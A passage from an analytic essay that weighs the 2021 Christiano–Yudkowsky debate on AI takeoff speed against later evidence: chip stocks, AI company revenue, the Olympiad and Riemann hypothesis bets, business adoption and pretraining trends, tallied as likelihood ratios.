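Christiano had expected Nvidia's margin to shrink and its shares to do worse than TSMC's. He would have won narrowly between September 2021 and September 2022, when both stocks fell by roughly a third or more and Nvidia's fell slightly further. Then ChatGPT appeared, and demand for AI chips rose sharply. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares were worth almost nine times their September 2021 price, and TSMC's about 2.6 times.

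Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, also rose, contrary to Christiano's expectation, from 65% in the year to January 2022 to 75% three years later. He was right that a general boom would lift Nvidia but wrong that rivals would soon take much of the profit, so who won would have depended on the length of the bet.

### What the totals overstate and miss

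Adding up the industry's figures counts a lot of money more than once. Huang said a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. Anyone who adds Nvidia's sales to the cloud companies' capital expenditure therefore counts that $35 billion twice. When Anthropic rents the data centre, its payments appear both as its own costs and as the cloud company's revenue.

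Suppliers also invest in their customers. Google owns part of Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121 billion for computing. Some of Google's investment can return to it as cloud revenue, which makes both AI investment and cloud sales look stronger than outside demand alone would. This matters less for Anthropic's revenue. About three-quarters of that revenue came from some 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year. Some of Anthropic's revenue may not last, as the company estimated that 5 to 7% of it came from customers it later found were breaking its rules.

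Revenue also fails to capture much of AI's value and use. Sacra estimates that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. Most of them pay nothing, so little of the value they get from it appears in OpenAI's revenue. Google uses AI to improve its search engine and advertising but doesn't report the resulting income as AI revenue. Competition also hides some of the growth. Anthropic said that lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters, even though customers were using its models more. Yudkowsky had warned about this in 2021.

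### Signs of slowing

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's plan. Forlini, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, partly blamed a poor reception for its latest model, GPT-6.2. The stall will take longer to appear in earned revenue. Even if the annualised figure stays flat until the end of the year, OpenAI would earn about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third.

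Two flat months are weak evidence of a lasting change. OpenAI had already been through a slower period before its strong third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Nvidia's shares fell 8% on the day of Forlini's article, but Huang had faced a hostile Senate hearing the day before, so the fall can't be attributed entirely to OpenAI.

Anthropic has slowed as well, from growth of 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, it would still grow nearly fivefold in a year. Sacra's annualised estimates rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, a rate of only about 2.3-fold a year. Williams thought that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products might be nearing saturation, while Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

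## Whether the record favours either view

The growth of AI since 2021 is modest evidence for Christiano's view. He had said that a small AI industry would count against him, and the industry became very large, while Yudkowsky's view allowed for either outcome. If a boom of this size was twice as likely on Christiano's view as on Yudkowsky's, someone who began by giving the two views equal odds should now put 67% on Christiano's. A ratio much above 2 is hard to defend, because Yudkowsky thought romantic chatbots alone might become a large industry.

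Yudkowsky's $50 billion threshold adds little to this. The industry has passed it if spending on a whole AGI megaproject counts, but anyone who has already counted the boom as evidence would be counting the same money twice. If the money must go to one model, no published figure comes close, so the threshold gives no reason to update.

The two larger signs, the $10 trillion model and the enormous salaries, were poor tests of Christiano's view. In a comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano said he didn't expect many programmers ever to earn even $10 million a year, and he expected a $10 trillion training run only after humanity had already faced the danger from misaligned AI. So the absence of both in 2026 isn't evidence against his view.

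AI is still small by another of Christiano's markers, its share of the economy. He had said that if takeoff were fast, AI companies would most likely be only 1% of the economy when it happened. The four biggest spenders' planned capital expenditure for 2026 is about 0.5% of world output, and the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is about 0.1%. If AI began to transform the economy next year, AI companies would be roughly as small as Christiano expected them to be if he was wrong about takeoff.

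### Whether AGI could still come from a small group

AI revenue would be very weak evidence about takeoff if the dangerous system came from outside the industry that earns it. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, argued in *Foom and Doom 1* (2025) that this is likely. He doesn't expect large language models to reach superintelligence. He thinks the human cortex runs a fairly simple general learning method that nobody has yet worked out, noting that the same kind of brain learned both to farm and to build rockets. An AI using that method might look useless beside existing products at first. Byrnes guesses that once it did anything impressive, it might need no more than about 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent. He also thinks it would need far less computing power than today's models, so a small group could afford it.

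In 2021, Yudkowsky didn't think that making existing networks bigger would produce AGI. He expected it to take at least one more big insight, perhaps as many as four. He compared investors who might miss the right line of research to someone who wanted faster animals and kept improving cheetahs, because humans couldn't outrun cheetahs until they built cars. Christiano answered that humans are good at breeding animals, so the investor should have had them breeding faster cheetahs long before they built cars. In the same way, weaker AI should help people do research well before it can replace them. The record supports Christiano on this point. By October 2026, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

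Christiano agreed that his view depended on world-changing AI coming from mainstream research, which he expected for two reasons. First, he thought a new method that came within a factor of four of the best existing one on tasks people care about would already excite many researchers and attract money. Second, he guessed that a year of progress in software was equivalent to about a doubling of hardware. At that rate, a group with a thousandth of a large laboratory's computing power would need a ten-year lead in software to match it. Byrnes's scenario avoids this problem only if the missing method needs as little computing power to run as Byrnes thinks.

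Nothing since 2021 refutes Byrnes, because the world he describes would look like the present one until somebody found the method. His scenario becomes a little less likely to matter with each new ability language models gain, since they might reach AGI first. Christiano wrote in a later comment that nine people taking over the world with AI looked even crazier than when the debate began. He thought the debate was now about whether a $10 trillion company could suddenly grow to $300 trillion. That would still be a fast takeoff, and high revenue beforehand would not rule it out.

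### The Olympiad bet

The two men found one forecast about mathematics to stake some credit on. They also gave odds on a much harder problem, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

| Event | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI able to win Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 (first odds, November 2021) | Under 4% | At least 16% | Happened in July 2025 |
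| AI wins gold at an Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 (registered in February 2022) | 8% | 16% | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI solves the hardest problem at one of those Olympiads | 4% | None given | The 2025 gold winners did not |
| Automated proof of the Riemann hypothesis before sustained 7% yearly growth in world output | 1 in 3 | None given | Proof in November 2026, with human guidance |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis before the end of the world | None given | 40 to 65% | Happened |

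The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems over two days. Christiano's first odds were a quick guess. When he looked at past problems and medal thresholds, he saw that an AI might win gold in a lucky year without solving anything very hard, so he doubled his figure. The registered terms required the AI to exist before the contest and to keep to the contestants' time limits. Yudkowsky wanted to ignore an existing prize challenge's requirement that developers publish their AI beforehand, because publication had nothing to do with ability.

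Christiano later explained, on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, how he would judge the result. He would accept proofs in ordinary language or in computer code, but give no partial credit. A company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Olympiad officials graded Google's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. Prediction market prices had implied that a gold was unlikely that year. Yudkowsky won the bet, and a comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reports that Christiano confirmed it.

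Yudkowsky had thought an AI gold medal twice as likely as Christiano had, so the result favoured him by a likelihood ratio of 2, which Christiano called one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit. Christiano had also said in advance that losing would raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, which is a large update from a school mathematics contest.

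Christiano gave reasons to discount the bet. He had never worked on theorem proving, there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and the field had attracted little money. The bet therefore didn't test his claim that progress is smooth where many people compete for large profits. His odds may also have been unusual for someone with his view. One commenter thought most deep-learning researchers would put the chance above even Yudkowsky's 16%, and Christiano said this made him uneasy about the bet. Other experts had also been too pessimistic. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's attempt, had forecast in 2021 that by July 2025 AI would score only 30% on a much easier set of problems.

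The methods the companies used matter more than the medal. Christiano had said it would generally favour Yudkowsky if enlarging networks stopped working and a clever idea then produced something dramatic. OpenAI's result looks a bit like that. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said Wei's small team had pursued an idea few people believed in. But Google got the same score with a somewhat different method, which is how Christiano would expect a crowded field to behave. Google had also scored 28 the year before, one problem short of 35, although its system took longer than the contest allowed.

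The jump in ability may have been smaller still. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than anything it had solved. So the bet should keep its full ratio of 2 as a test of who forecast better, but perhaps only 1.5 as evidence about takeoff. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote that four years of public AI progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

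### The Riemann hypothesis

Christiano gave his one-in-three chance on 22 September 2021 and guessed that Yudkowsky's figure for the same event was above 90%. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he was confident that the growth wouldn't come before the world ended, but much less confident that the proof would come first. He gave the proof about 65% if AGI was a long way off and 40% if it was coming within five years, because in a rush perhaps nobody would get around to it. He never gave a figure for Christiano's version. If he expected almost no growth of that kind before the end, his figure should have been close to 40 to 65%.

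Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The proof is correct, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, issued a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code by then. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs checked the logic. World output was growing at a little over 3% a year, so the proof came before any sharp rise in economic growth.

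It is less clear whether the proof was automated. In a statement quoted in Yates's *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026), Alpöge said he found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis but had found a lesser new result while trying. A strict judge could therefore say that Christiano's event still hasn't happened.

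If it has, the ratio is between 1.2 (40% against 33%) and 2 (65% against 33%) in Yudkowsky's favour. The proof carries less than its full weight for someone who has already counted the Olympiad medal, because both came from AI improving at mathematics faster than Christiano had expected.

Christiano never thought such a proof would reveal much about takeoff. Two days after giving his odds, he said a proof would not be very surprising. He didn't know how hard formal mathematics was compared with the useful things AI might do. His naive guess was somewhere in the middle, but the mathematics looked easier to him because it resembled board games and an obvious approach was already working. He also expected 7% growth to come fairly near the end, which left plenty of time for a proof first. Yudkowsky suspected that machine learning might be able to prove the hypothesis while still lacking major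 ideas needed for AGI.

The order of events fits Christiano's account better. Anthropic had already raised its $141 billion when Alpöge announced his proof, whereas in Yudkowsky's story about Jeff Bezos, the proof brought in the money.

### Impressive AI and its effect on business

Christiano said he would be troubled by AI that looked very smart but added little value. AI that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis certainly looks smart, yet only about a quarter of American companies use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before.

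These figures are weaker evidence against Christiano than they look. McKinsey's 37% is a share of companies, so it can stay flat while the gains inside those companies grow. Competition can also force companies to pass the gains on to customers through lower prices, leaving profits unchanged. And customers are unlikely to pay OpenAI and Anthropic about $130 billion a year for something of little value. Christiano's more specific warning sign was AI that could fully replace programmers while investment in improving it stayed small, and that sign is absent because investment has been very large.

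AI is also spreading quickly by historical standards. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the personal computer took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way, and AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' did at the same stage. The essay's median guess is that AI will do half of all knowledge work within ten years of being able to do 90% of it.

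That could still be too slow for Christiano. The essay's median guess is that AI will take only four years to go from that same level of ability to outperforming the greatest human experts in most fields. If both guesses are right, superhuman AI will exist before businesses have finished adopting less capable AI, and possibly before world output has doubled. So the slow uptake slightly favours Yudkowsky, by a ratio of perhaps 1 to 1.5, even though adoption has been faster than for earlier technologies.

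### Breaks in trend

Christiano expected sudden jumps to become rarer and smaller as AI attracted more people and money. OpenAI's pretraining record is the most serious recent evidence against this. It tracks loss on OpenAI's own code, a measure of how badly a model predicts code it has not seen. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from a model's size, data and computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

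Few problems in AI have more people working on them than this one. Yudkowsky expected occasional jumps above the trend when somebody found an algorithm as important as the transformer. But he also expected well-known measures to stay on trend, so he hadn't predicted this jump either.

How much the acceleration favours Yudkowsky depends on what caused it. A single brilliant idea would be strong evidence for his view, while many small improvements or much more computing power would fit Christiano's. If AI did a good deal of the research, the result is little evidence for either view over the other, because Christiano's side had always expected AI to speed up its own development before AGI. The data also cover less than a year at one company. A likelihood ratio between 1 and 2 in Yudkowsky's favour seems about right.

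Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt. Its internal index of AI ability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. All of this is close to what Christiano would have predicted. But by late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if the work is getting harder and AI's help is keeping progress steady, but together they make Google's experience weak evidence for either man's view.

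Multiplying these ratios gives a rough total. The boom favours Christiano by a factor of about 2. The two mathematical results together favour Yudkowsky by a factor of between 1.5 and 3, business use by between 1 and 1.5, and the pretraining data by between 1 and 2. The total ranges from 1.3 to 1 in Christiano's favour to 4.5 to 1 in Yudkowsky's. Most of that range favours Yudkowsky, but the range rests on judgement as much as on either man's stated odds. Someone who gave Christiano's view a probability of 80% in 2021 would now give it between 47% and 84%.
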